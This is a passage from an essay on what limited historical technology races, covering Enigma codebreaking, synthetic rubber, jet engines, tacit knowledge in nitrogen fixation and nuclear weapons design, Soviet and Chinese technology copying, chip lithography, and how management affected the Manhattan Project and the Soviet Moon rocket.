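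Turing designed a machine called the bombe to exploit these loops. It contained many copies of the Enigma rotors, wired together to match the pairs, and it ran through all 17,576 positions for one rotor order. At each position it tested a guess about which letter the plugboard swapped with, say, A. Following that guess around the loops nearly always led to a contradiction, such as A having two partners. Gordon Welchman, another mathematician, added wiring that exposed many more contradictions. It relied on the plugboard cables working both ways, so that if A swapped with K, then K swapped with A. The bombe stopped when it found a position without a contradiction, and somebody checked the result by hand.

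The method avoided a search through the 150 trillion plugboard arrangements. It left 60 × 17,576 rotor settings, or about a million, which a machine could search. If one run takes 20 minutes, a single bombe needs 20 hours to test all 60 rotor orders, while ten bombes need two hours. Once Turing and Welchman had the idea, the speed depended largely on the number of machines and people to run them.

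#### The letter to Churchill

The first bombe arrived in March 1940. By October 1941 Bletchley had a reasonable supply of bombes but not enough ordinary staff. Turing, Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry bypassed their superiors and wrote to the prime minister. They said in the letter (*Letter to Winston Churchill*, published in 2004) that they had been "well supplied" with bombes but that some work was late and some was not being done at all.

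They listed three staff shortages. The section that ran punched-card machines needed about twenty more untrained clerks and had stopped working night shifts, which delayed the daily solution of naval Enigma by at least twelve hours. Since May, the codebreakers had been unable to decode all the army and air force messages picked up in the Middle East because they lacked about twenty trained typists. Members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, promised in July to test the results from the bombes, had not arrived. They admitted that this last shortage had not delayed any results, but it took staff away from other work.

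Churchill ordered his chief military assistant to give the codebreakers everything they wanted "on extreme priority". According to a note of 18 November, kept with the scanned *Alan Turing letter* (1941), the head of the intelligence service reported that Bletchley was getting its new workers very quickly. Milner-Barry recalled in 1986 that the staff bottlenecks disappeared almost from the day of the letter and bombes arrived faster.

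The four men ranked their complaints and conceded that one of the three problems had done no damage, which makes the other two more believable, even though anyone asking for staff has a reason to exaggerate. If they were right, twenty more clerks would have saved half a day on every naval key, at a time when the settings changed daily. The clerks' wages were tiny compared with the cost of the bombes. Clerks count here as a physical resource, and in October 1941 they were scarcer at Bletchley than mathematicians. In 1939, before anyone had a bombe, twenty more clerks would have made little difference.

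#### The fourth rotor

In February 1942 German submarines in the Atlantic began to use an Enigma with a fourth rotor, which multiplied the number of positions by 26. The navy also chose its three main rotors from a set of eight, so there were 336 possible orders instead of 60. At 20 minutes a run, one of the existing bombes would have needed 112 hours to test every order on the three-rotor naval machine and about four months on the four-rotor one. The codebreakers could often rule out many of the orders beforehand, but they still could not read most of the submarine traffic for ten months.

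The codebreakers regained access that December using codebooks that British sailors had taken from a sinking submarine, U-559. The books supplied cribs and revealed a weakness in how operators used the fourth rotor for weather reports. A more lasting solution required faster machines, so the US Navy had the National Cash Register Company in Dayton, Ohio, build more than a hundred four-rotor bombes. These began to enter service in 1943 and took over much of the work on submarine messages.

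The new machines used the same basic idea as Turing's, so manufacturing capacity mattered more here than another mathematical breakthrough. But building them also took engineering skill, because it was hard to make reliable electrical contact with rotors that spun so fast. British engineers struggled with their own four-rotor machines.

### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquest of South East Asia in early 1942 deprived the United States of 97% of its natural rubber. Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, calculates that the government spent about $700 million on 51 plants to make synthetic rubber instead, and about $2 million a day to run them. Most of the output was Buna S, a rubber suitable for tyres. Production rose from about 3,800 tonnes in 1942 to 185,000 in 1943, 681,000 in 1944 and 731,000 in 1945, according to Streb, in *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological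 Change?*

American companies already had the recipe for synthetic rubber. The German chemical company I. G. Farben had developed Buna S in 1929, and Standard Oil of New Jersey had acquired the American rights through a pre-war partnership. A plant makes Buna S by joining roughly three parts butadiene, a gas, with one part styrene, a liquid, into long chains. Styrene was already on sale, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so almost nobody had experience making it.

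Manufacturers could make butadiene from petroleum or alcohol. Standard Oil originally planned to use only petroleum, which promised cheaper rubber after the war and a market for its refinery by-products. But The West Virginia Encyclopedia reports that the chemical company Union Carbide developed an alcohol process within six months of the government's request in August 1940, and officials later added alcohol plants to the programme. Figures in Solo's *Synthetic Rubber* (1959), a study for the US Senate, show that the two kinds of plant performed differently.

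| Source of butadiene | Capacity given top priority, tons a year | Output in 1943, tons | Output in 1944, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 220,000 | 129,685 | 361,731 |
| Petroleum | 184,000 | 27,750 | 195,874 |

The alcohol plants eventually ran at up to 213% of their rated capacity. Their butadiene cost about four times as much as butadiene made from petroleum, by Streb's account, but it came much sooner. The alcohol could also be made from large grain surpluses, whereas the petroleum plants competed with aviation fuel production for ingredients and equipment. Field doubts that the Allies could have invaded France in June 1944 without the alcohol plants.

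#### What held up the rubber

A committee appointed by President Roosevelt called for 596,000 tons of synthetic rubber of all kinds in 1943, but the plants made only 217,235. Solo blames the shortfall "above all" on shortages of equipment, raw materials and manpower, which would make it mainly a failure to provide physical resources.

Solo's own evidence also points to missing know-how. One petroleum plant never exceeded 60% of its capacity in 1944 because of trouble with the process. The worst disappointment was butyl, a different synthetic rubber that Standard Oil had invented. The committee wanted 60,000 tons in 1943 and got 1,373. The first unit opened early that year, but Standard Oil had to redesign it and did not settle on a satisfactory method until June 1944, a problem that more steel would not have fixed. Solo concludes that planners in a hurry should favour simple, proven processes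 and heavily discount even the best experts' forecasts for new ones.

It seems that choosing the right route could have replaced both extra engineers and extra plant. Solo calculates that another 163,000 tons of alcohol capacity would have been enough to match the highest butadiene output of the war, whereas the government built 415,500 tons of petroleum capacity. That comparison benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have counted on the alcohol plants running at twice their rated capacity. But critics had argued for more alcohol plants at the time, saying the process was simpler and already worked abroad.

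#### Whether research added to the supply

The government also paid companies and universities for research on synthetic rubber, spending about $41 million by 1952. Solo found that nearly all the important inventions of the following years came from companies outside this programme. Morris (2017), in *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, likewise judges it "ultimately a failure", better at improving existing products than at creating new ones. Solo and Streb both blame an agreement to share patents, which left companies with little to gain from a discovery.

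Those verdicts are mainly about new inventions, and most of Solo's examples date from after the war, so they don't directly measure how much rubber the research added before 1945. The Polymer Science Learning Center describes several small wartime improvements. Researchers learned to stop the reaction at 72% completion, before the rubber turned into an unworkable gel, and traced unpredictable delays in the reaction to differences between batches of soap. These improvements probably helped the plants run reliably. But the basic product already worked, and the improvements could not supply the missing butadiene.

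The history of "cold rubber", a tougher form of Buna S made at a lower temperature, suggests that bigger inventions would not have helped much either, because factories could not get the equipment to use them. Researchers at the tyre company B. F. Goodrich told Solo that the firm held nine patents on a complete process before the war. They had proposed it to the government, which turned it down because refrigeration machinery was too scarce. Tyre makers also resisted any change that would disrupt production.

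Shortages of plant and ingredients limited the supply of ordinary tyres, but the heaviest tyres required an invention that the war effort badly needed and did not get, a synthetic version of natural rubber. Buna S overheated under heavy loads, so manufacturers still had to use natural rubber for aircraft tyres and large truck tyres. In the first half of 1944, stocks of synthetic rubber more than doubled because factories could not use it all. Meanwhile, the stock of natural rubber was shrinking, and it fell to 93,650 long tons by the end of the year. Three tyre companies announced synthetic versions of natural rubber in 1955. With such a material in 1944, the country could have used its surplus capacity.

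Field points out that a large enough stockpile of natural rubber would have made the whole effort unnecessary, though by the spring of 1942 it was too late to buy one. He estimates that buying and storing as much natural rubber as the synthetic plants produced during the war would have cost about $780 million, compared with $2.16 billion to build and run the plants. He assumes that these purchases would not have pushed up the price, which may be optimistic, though growers in South East Asia did have spare capacity.

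### The Jumo 004 jet engine

The Jumo 004, made by the German company Junkers, was the first jet engine to go into mass production. Junkers built about 8,000, mainly for the Messerschmitt Me 262 fighter. In this type of engine, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The turbine blades have to bear enormous forces while red-hot. Under these conditions ordinary steel creeps, slowly stretching until it fails. Engineers usually prevented this with nickel-rich alloys and added chromium to stop the hot metal from corroding, but Germany was short of both metals.

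The first version of the engine ran in 1940 and used scarce metals freely. Project leader Anselm Franz and his team then redesigned it for mass production. They made the combustion chambers from mild steel with a thin coating of aluminium. Later they made the turbine blades hollow so that air from the compressor could cool them. Junkers also produced some blades from an alloy that used manganese instead of nickel. The engines typically lasted only 10 to 25 hours.

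Franz's team designed around the shortage of metal well enough for the aircraft to fly. More nickel would have made the engines last longer and might have spared the team some of the redesign. It would not have solved everything, because turbine blades also broke from vibration in 1943. Engineers had to reshape the blades and lower the engine's top speed before they could produce the engine in quantity.

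In *Making Jet Engines in World War II* (2016), the historian Hermione Giffard argues that Germany made more jet engines than Britain or the United States largely because they could replace piston engines that cost more to build, not because Germany was technically ahead. The materials for a Jumo 004 jet engine cost about 10,000 marks, against 35,000 for the Jumo 213, an advanced piston engine from the same company. Less skilled workers could build the jet engine in about 375 hours, while the BMW 801, another piston engine, took 1,400. The jet engine also ran on diesel oil or fuel made from coal, while piston engines needed high-grade petrol.

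Her argument is consistent with Germany building far more jet engines than Britain during the war, despite a shortage of nickel alloys. Britain had better access to these alloys and a strong group of jet designers, so it should have built more if good materials and good designers had decided the numbers.

An Me 262 needed two engines, so the savings were smaller than the price of one suggests. The pair cost a little over half as much in materials as a single Jumo 213 piston engine. If the piston engine lasted even twice as long, the jets cost more per hour of flying. That may not have mattered much by 1944, since fighters were often shot down before their engines wore out. Germany built about 1,400 Me 262s, but only a few hundred fought, partly for lack of fuel and trained pilots, so longer-lasting engines alone would not have put many more in the air.

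## How know-how moves between countries and firms

After Germany surrendered, the Allies had plenty of Jumo 004 engines to examine, but they also sought the people who had designed them. Anselm Franz moved to the United States, and in October 1946 the Soviet Union took many of Junkers' engineers east by train with little warning. Both governments evidently doubted that their own engineers could learn enough from an engine and its drawings.

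Sociologists use the term tacit knowledge for know-how that people gain by practice and that documents do not fully convey. If this knowledge matters a great deal, a country with money, steel and blueprints may still be short of talent, and must bring in someone who has done the work before or repeat much of the original learning. If it matters little, people can learn the work from written sources, and rivals soon differ only in their physical resources.

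In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make the best-known argument that tacit knowledge matters. In the version reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would let somebody else do it. Tacit skills also decay without practice. If everyone who has them dies without training a successor, a later team has to relearn them, even if it has all the diagrams.

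Published science has the same gaps. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded using published articles alone, and all that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. In one case the laser failed because its electrical leads were too long. No article had mentioned this problem, because the scientists who wrote them did not know that lead length mattered.

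A failed copy does not prove that the copier lacked tacit knowledge, since it may also have lacked time or materials. A better test is to compare two teams with the same resources, only one of which has done the work before. Something close to this comparison occurred in the United States in 1917.

### Two nitrate plants in Alabama

Explosives need nitrogen compounds. The United States got most of its supply from Chilean nitrate and from a by-product of making coke. Germany, cut off from Chile by the British blockade, relied increasingly on a process that the chemist Fritz Haber had demonstrated in 1909. The process made ammonia by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over a catalyst at high temperature and pressure.

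Carl Bosch's team at the German chemical company BASF needed about four years to turn Haber's apparatus into a factory. According to AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, an early steel reactor lasted only 80 hours because the process removed carbon from the steel. The engineers lined the reactor with soft iron, which contains almost no carbon, and cut grooves to let hydrogen escape. They also had to work out how to heat the incoming gas and the catalyst. The first plant opened at Oppau in September 1913 and could make 30 tonnes a day.

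President Wilson chose Sheffield, Alabama, as the site for American nitrate production on 28 September 1917. ROAR's *Nitrate Plant*, a university archive of photographs, records that two plants there were nearly complete within a year. Plant No. 1 used a version of Haber's process that the General Chemical Company, an American firm, had altered to run at lower pressure. Although Congress had just given American firms access to German patents, and the government supplied money and materials freely, Plant No. 1 never worked well enough to produce ammonia regularly.

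Plant No. 2 used the older cyanamide process, in which calcium carbide from an electric furnace absorbs nitrogen. The American Cyanamid Company, which had been running the same process at Niagara Falls since 1909, built the plant. Plant No. 2 passed its trial runs around the time the war ended in November 1918.

The two plants had the same customer, labour market and deadline, so a general shortage of physical resources cannot explain why only one worked. The builders' experience probably explains at least part of the difference. BASF's patents covered the process but left out much of what an operator needed to know, especially about the catalyst. The comparison is imperfect, because the cyanamide process was easier, as it did not need high pressure, and General Chemical was trying out a variation rather than copying a proven design. General Chemical also had about a year, whereas BASF had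 taken four. The failure therefore shows that patents and money could not replace experience within a year, but not whether five years would have been enough.

*Nitrogen its fixation its uses in peace and war*, written soon afterwards, put the cost of the government's nitrogen plants at about $100 million and said they had been idle since the war.

American firms acquired the skill through domestic research and by buying European processes. General Chemical kept working on its process, became part of Allied Chemical in 1920, and opened a small plant near Syracuse, New York, in 1921. The government set up a nitrogen research laboratory in 1919, with a staff of about 110, including 35 to 50 chemists, according to the Science History Institute's *Model of a synthetic ammonia plant*. Other firms bought European processes. *First Steps* (Travis, 2021) describes how the industry grew in the 1920s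 on methods developed in Britain, Italy and elsewhere, as well as in Germany. The chemical company Du Pont, which became one of the two big American producers, owed its success to a process developed by the Italian Luigi Casale. By buying a process that already worked, Du Pont avoided most of the failures that General Chemical had been through.

In 1919 British engineers inspected the German ammonia plant at Oppau, which gave them better access than any patent could, but the staff stopped the machinery and would not explain it. The British firm Brunner Mond is usually said to have then bought information from two engineers from Alsace who had worked there. Even with this help, Brunner Mond did not produce its first ammonia at Billingham until the end of 1924, about five years after the inspection.

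### Bomb design from the library

MacKenzie and Spinardi think nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge too. Part of their evidence is that the founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the work. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up that autumn, provided for 43 people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The basic physics was well understood by 1943, and most of the extra people worked on practical problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

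Mackenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that even their best computer programs left out important physics, and they considered a prediction fairly good if the explosion came within 25% of it. They had to judge how far to trust a calculation, a skill that younger designers learned from older ones. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers in the mid-1990s.

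MacKenzie and Spinardi's historical evidence is weaker, because it relies on how long countries took to test a bomb, which also depended on when they had plutonium. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description of the American plutonium bomb, yet took slightly longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and also took longer than the Manhattan Project. But the Soviet designers had to wait for plutonium, and Britain produced its first plutonium metal only in 1952, the year of its first test, so neither test date shows how long the design took. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium took a massive effort, though they think the missing skills mattered too.

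The Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran an experiment that required only a weapon design, so there was no wait for plutonium. The laboratory wanted to know whether a country without access to secrets could produce a credible design. In the spring of 1964 it gave the job to two physicists with new PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn later left. None of them had worked on weapons, and they could use only open literature and the laboratory's unclassified computing and technical support. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the organisers feared that a raised eyebrow might give something away. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the parts of the record that censors released.

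Livermore expected the Nth Country Experiment, as it was called, to last a year. It took until April 1967, but the physicists worked only part-time, for a total of about three person-years. They then spent months briefing officials before anyone told them whether their design would have worked. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, said the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

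F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, also at Livermore, were less impressed. They wrote that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with the young physicists' figures and that confidence in the predicted yield was "unwarranted". Their critique was printed in the experiment's report and is quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, adds that nothing in the released text implies that anyone but the designers expected the weapon to work as planned.

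Both judgements could be right, since a bomb can miss its predicted yield by a wide margin and still destroy a city. Frank's remark comes from Dobson's memory, but Frank also told official audiences that the experiment had succeeded. The design was therefore probably workable, but its designers could not know how workable. MacKenzie and Spinardi say designers learn to judge this from each other.

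The experiment provides little evidence about the other half of their argument, which concerns building, because nobody made the device. The exercise assumed that the imaginary country already had factories and workshops, whereas most of the thousands of people at Los Alamos had worked on manufacturing problems. Also, not just any three physicists could have done the design work. Frank placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and said that the laboratory chose its postdoctoral staff for their ability to do independent research.

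They also had advantages over the wartime scientists. They knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. With a library, a few good physicists could do on paper much of the work that had occupied an extraordinary group in 1943. A new nuclear state in the 1960s was therefore much less likely to be limited by a lack of bomb designers than by a lack of fissile material, which the report expected to take most of the money. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept much of this. They concede that earlier programmes show how hard the task is, that the civilian nuclear industry teaches some of the skills, and that a crude weapon might take less time.

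### China after the Soviet advisers left

China decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955 and tested one on 16 October 1964. It started with Soviet help but lost that help halfway through.

The most famous scientist to return to China in these years was Qian Xuesen, a rocket expert who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the American authorities withdrew his security clearance on suspicion that he was a communist, then kept him in the country, partly so that whatever secrets he knew would go out of date. They let him leave in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China.

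Qian's field was missiles, although popular accounts sometimes credit him with the Chinese bomb. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, would probably have happened at about the same time if he had stayed in California. In China he built up an institute and trained engineers who had never seen a large rocket. The results mattered most in October 1966, when China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

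Many of the people who did design China's bomb had also studied abroad. Deng Jiaxian, who led the theoretical work, had a doctorate from Purdue University in Indiana. Peng Huanwu had worked with the physicist Max Born in Edinburgh, and Wang Ganchang had studied in Berlin. They brought back training in physics but no experience of making weapons.

That experience was supposed to come from the Soviet Union, as Lewis and Xue recount in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988). In October 1957 the Soviet government promised China a sample bomb and the related technical data. It sent advisers and equipment, including machinery for a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou. In June 1959 it refused to deliver the sample, and in the summer of 1960 it recalled all its experts from China, including more than 200 in the nuclear industry.

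The Soviet experts took many of their papers but had to leave the machinery at the Lanzhou enrichment plant. Chinese engineers finished the plant and learned to run it, and it produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, nine months before China's first nuclear test. They might have been quicker with the advisers, but it is hard to say by how much, because China was also in a famine and an economic collapse. Without the Soviet equipment, they would almost certainly have taken years longer. They did not have to work out how to make a diffusion barrier before building the plant, a problem that had delayed the Americans for over a year.

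China also had notes from a lecture that Soviet weapons scientists had given in 1958. One figure in the notes disagreed with the results of Deng's group, which repeated its calculation nine times. In 1961 Zhou Guangzhao, a theorist who had just come back from an international institute near Moscow, showed that the figure in the notes could not be right. If the lecturer had still been in Beijing, somebody could have asked him about it. China lost some months of work because the advisers had left, but it still built the bomb because it had theorists good enough to find the mistake.

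Some of the remaining skill was manual, which also counts as talent. In the spring of 1964 a lathe operator, Yuan Gongpu, machined the uranium core after months of practice on substitute material. A mistake would have wasted much of the country's supply.

China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic test. The same step took the United States more than seven years and the Soviet Union about six. As far as historians know, China had no foreign advisers for this work. Like the other late starters, it knew that the weapon was possible, and it had a team that had just designed and built an atomic bomb. That experience seems to have helped more than another set of foreign documents would have.

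### Soviet copies of Western computers

A copied bomb stays useful for decades, but computers improve so fast that a copy can be out of date when it appears.

Soviet engineers had built capable computers of their own, notably in Sergei Lebedev's group in Moscow. But machines from different institutes could not run each other's programs, and there was little software for any of them. In the late 1960s the government decided to copy System/360, a family of machines that the American company IBM had announced in 1964, so that Soviet users could run IBM's large stock of programs. The first Soviet and East European copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

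Chips were harder to copy than whole computers. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller describes how the official in charge of Soviet electronics ordered his engineers to copy a Texas Instruments chip exactly. Engineers can see a chip's layout under a microscope, but not how pure the chemicals were, how hot the furnace was or how the factory kept out dust, and they need to know all of that to make chips by the million. By the time they have worked it out, the original manufacturer has moved to smaller circuits and changed its process.

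If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a firm that copies the leader and is always five years behind makes chips with a little under a fifth as many transistors (2^2.5 is about 5.7). Even if it works as fast as the leader, it never catches up, because it starts each generation only after the leader has finished. Hiring the people who are developing the next generation would close the gap, but Soviet firms could rarely do that.

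A lack of tacit knowledge was only part of the problem. Western governments restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, and Soviet factories had few civilian customers and were rewarded more for quantity than for quality. With better machines and materials, the Soviet copies would have come sooner. Whether Soviet designers would have done better with their own computers is still disputed.

### Liang Mong-song's moves between chipmakers

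Chip companies can hire from each other, and Liang Mong-song's career shows how valuable one hire may be. Liang studied at Berkeley under Chenming Hu, whose group invented a three-dimensional transistor that later became standard. He spent about seventeen years at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, where he was a senior research director, and left in 2009. By 2011 he was working for its South Korean rival Samsung.

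TSMC sued him for passing on trade secrets, and in 2015 Taiwan's highest court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung had begun mass production with the new transistor, some months before TSMC. Samsung already had huge factories, thousands of engineers and a research partnership with IBM, so it might have succeeded without him. But it had trailed TSMC a few years earlier with much the same factories, which suggests that factories alone were not the limit.

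In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, the leading Chinese contract chipmaker. SMIC was then making 28-nanometre chips (the figure labels a generation of technology, and newer generations have smaller numbers). It began volume production at 14 nanometres in late 2019. In December 2020 Liang threatened to resign after a quarrel with the board. In his letter, which became public, he said that SMIC had finished developing its 7-nanometre process and that it lacked only a lithography machine, which it could not buy, to begin full work on 5 and 3 nanometres.

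Later events support what Liang said about his record in that letter, though he had every reason to praise himself. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, but the company has had to work towards the next generation with older machines. His arrival seems to have relieved a shortage of talent, after which equipment became the limit, so hiring someone equally skilled in 2021 would not have had the same effect.

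### China's effort to build an EUV machine

The machine that SMIC could not buy uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes it. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), it costs about $250 million. The machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, then focuses it with mirrors that take months to make. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV did not go on sale until 2019.

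A chipmaker that buys one of these machines gets the results of those eighteen years without repeating them. The know-how is stored in the equipment, as it was in the Soviet machinery at Lanzhou. To a customer such as TSMC, the machine is a physical resource, and more money buys more of them. Export controls prevent China from buying one, so it has to learn how to make one, which requires talent.

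Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a secret Shenzhen laboratory early that year. Many of the engineers were born in China and had recently retired. Sources told Reuters that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML staff. Recruiters offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Some engineers worked under false names and found former colleagues there doing the same.

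The project also tries to produce tacit knowledge from scratch. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from lithography machines while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed receive a bonus. The parts come from older ASML machines and second-hand markets. The prototype generates EUV light, but it had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it. The government wanted chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

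Reuters' sources blamed the prototype's shortcomings mainly on optics. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, so its engineers would not have learned to make them. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that 5,100 companies supply ASML. Much of the relevant experience is therefore outside ASML, the company China has recruited from. A few experienced mirror makers from Zeiss might now help the project more than many additional engineers from ASML.

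China's work on an older kind of machine supports the same conclusion. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer-wavelength light, and the best of them put a layer of liquid over the silicon to print finer detail. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reported that China planned to build about five of these in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 that ASML delivers in a typical year. Delays among component suppliers had held the number down. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the leading Chinese model has Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

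Other chipmaking equipment has been easier to replace. In 2025 Chinese suppliers provided more than 40% of the machines that Chinese factories bought for etching and for depositing thin films, but only 18% of their lithography equipment. Chinese firms can clearly learn advanced manufacturing. Lithography seems slower because each machine depends on many separate specialities, and a delay in any of them holds up the rest.

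By August 2026 the Shenzhen prototype had still not exposed a wafer, the thin silicon disc on which chips are made, according to Tom's Hardware. A group in Harbin had reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 in ASML's machines. In October Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Its output was 15 watts, about a fortieth of ASML's, according to *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, also from Tom's Hardware.

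Langdao Silex promised a commercial product in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that experts doubted China could develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Two South Korean professors told her that such announcements may be meant to weaken export controls or attract funding. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers then worked with the technology for thirteen years before they could use it for mass production. Based on that history, Low and colleagues take the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of commercial use in China. People close to the project gave Reuters a date of 2030, but they were talking about a first working chip.

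## Political commitment and management as the limit

The Shenzhen laboratory could hire former ASML engineers because the Chinese government had already decided to build an EUV machine and was willing to pay for it. In some earlier races, scientists and materials were available, but nobody in authority had decided to use them, or the people in charge used them badly. This caused delays that would not show up in a count of physicists or tons of uranium.

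### The slow American start

President Roosevelt's Uranium Committee first met on 21 October 1939. Lyman Briggs, director of the Bureau of Standards, chaired it, and the other two members were ordnance officers. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the physicists Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller attended as guests, so the committee had access to talent. Its first grant was $6,000 for materials such as graphite.

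Ord reports that the government spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three, 120 times as much. That ratio makes the early neglect look worse than it was, because research costs less than construction and normally comes first. For example, nobody could have spent hundreds of millions on calutrons in 1940, because Lawrence had not yet invented them.

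Stronger evidence of poor direction is how little it took to get work moving among people who had been available all along. In the spring of 1941 Lawrence complained about the committee to Vannevar Bush, who made him an adviser to Briggs. According to the Atomic Archive, his appointment quickly produced money for plutonium research at Berkeley and for an instrument at Minnesota that separated small samples of isotopes.

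Briggs also received the MAUD reports from Britain. After weeks without a reply, Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to Washington in late August 1941. According to the Nuclear Museum, he found that Briggs had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant went to Lawrence, and they pressed the case until it reached Bush.

Bush, however, already had the July draft of the report. He ordered a new review from the National Academy of Sciences (1941), which made an explosion in uranium-235 its "special objective" and supported the British conclusion. Bush sent the review to Roosevelt on 27 November. Roosevelt did not answer until 19 January 1942, but by then Bush had appointed Lawrence and two other scientists to run the research and an engineer to plan the plants, according to the Nuclear Museum.

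Briggs's silence alone probably delayed the bomb project by a few months. The slow pace of the previous two years delayed it more, though even an energetic chairman would have struggled to get a large budget without an estimate of the critical mass.

Reactor research could have used money sooner. Fermi's group knew by 1940 that graphite was promising, but did not have enough pure graphite and uranium for a chain reaction until late 1942. An earlier reactor would have produced plutonium samples sooner, and so exposed the problem that ruled out the plutonium gun sooner.

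### What changed under Groves

Roosevelt approved the army's role in June 1942, and Colonel James Marshall took charge of it. Marshall hesitated to buy the land in Tennessee for the separation plants before scientists had proved that any of the processes worked. Groves replaced him as the project's leader on 17 September, and within two days had ordered the purchase and obtained top priority for supplies.

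On 18 September his deputy also bought about 1,200 tons of rich uranium ore stored in a warehouse on Staten Island, New York. Edgar Sengier, the head of a Belgian mining company, had shipped it from the Congo in 1940 and had tried for months to interest American officials in it. A shortage of uranium held back the Soviet and Japanese programmes, but American officials had neglected to buy a large supply that was already in the country.

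The project's scientists and political backing were much the same in September 1942 as in August, so Groves was probably responsible for most of the sudden progress. It is harder to say how much sooner the bomb came because of him. Groves could buy land and ore in a day, but he could not get a good diffusion barrier just by ordering people to find one, and the barrier was still causing trouble two years later.

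Britain, by contrast, took the bomb seriously a year before the United States did, and its committee worked well. But the country could not spare the factories or labour in wartime, and its scientists eventually joined the American project.

### Apollo and the N1

President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing on 25 May 1961. The Soviet leadership did not approve a rival landing, planned for 1967 or 1968, until 3 August 1964. It gave the job to Sergei Korolev, whose design bureau had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit. His rocket, the N1, was nearly as tall as the American Saturn V.

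| | Apollo | N1 and its lunar spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Landing approved | May 1961 | August 1964 |
| Cost | $25.4 billion | about 3.6 billion roubles by 1973 ($4 billion at the official exchange rate) |
| Workforce | about 400,000 people at the peak | about 500 organisations under 26 ministries and departments, with no firm headcount |
| First-stage engines | 5 | 30 |
| Whole first stage fired on the ground | from 1965 | never |
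| Launches of the rocket | 13, none lost | 4, all lost |

The official exchange rate is a poor guide to what roubles could buy, but the Soviet programme was clearly much smaller. It also started too late. Apollo took eight years and two months from Kennedy's speech to the landing in July 1969, and at the same pace the Soviet Union would have landed in the autumn of 1972. The late start is enough to explain who won, but not why the N1 never worked.

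- On 21 February 1969 vibration broke a pipe and started a fire, and the control system shut down every engine after about 69 seconds.
- On 3 July 1969 an oxygen pump exploded just after lift-off. The rocket fell back and wrecked its launch pad.
- On 27 June 1971 swirling exhaust gases made the rocket roll faster than its steering could correct, and it broke up in less than a minute.
- On 23 November 1972 the rocket exploded after 107 seconds, shortly before its first stage had finished. Engineers disagreed over whether a pump had failed or the planned shutdown of six engines had sent a surge of pressure through the pipes.

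The Americans fired every Saturn V first stage on a test stand before launch, but the Soviet Union never built a stand for the N1's. The N1's engines could not be fired twice, so workers tested two from each batch of six and installed the other four untested. A full ground firing would probably have revealed the vibration, and perhaps the faults behind the second and fourth failures. It would not have revealed the roll, which happened only in flight.

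The test stand was missing mainly for lack of money and time. Korolev left it out to meet his deadline, over the objections of his head of testing, Leonid Voskresensky. With Apollo's budget and three more years, Korolev might well have built one.

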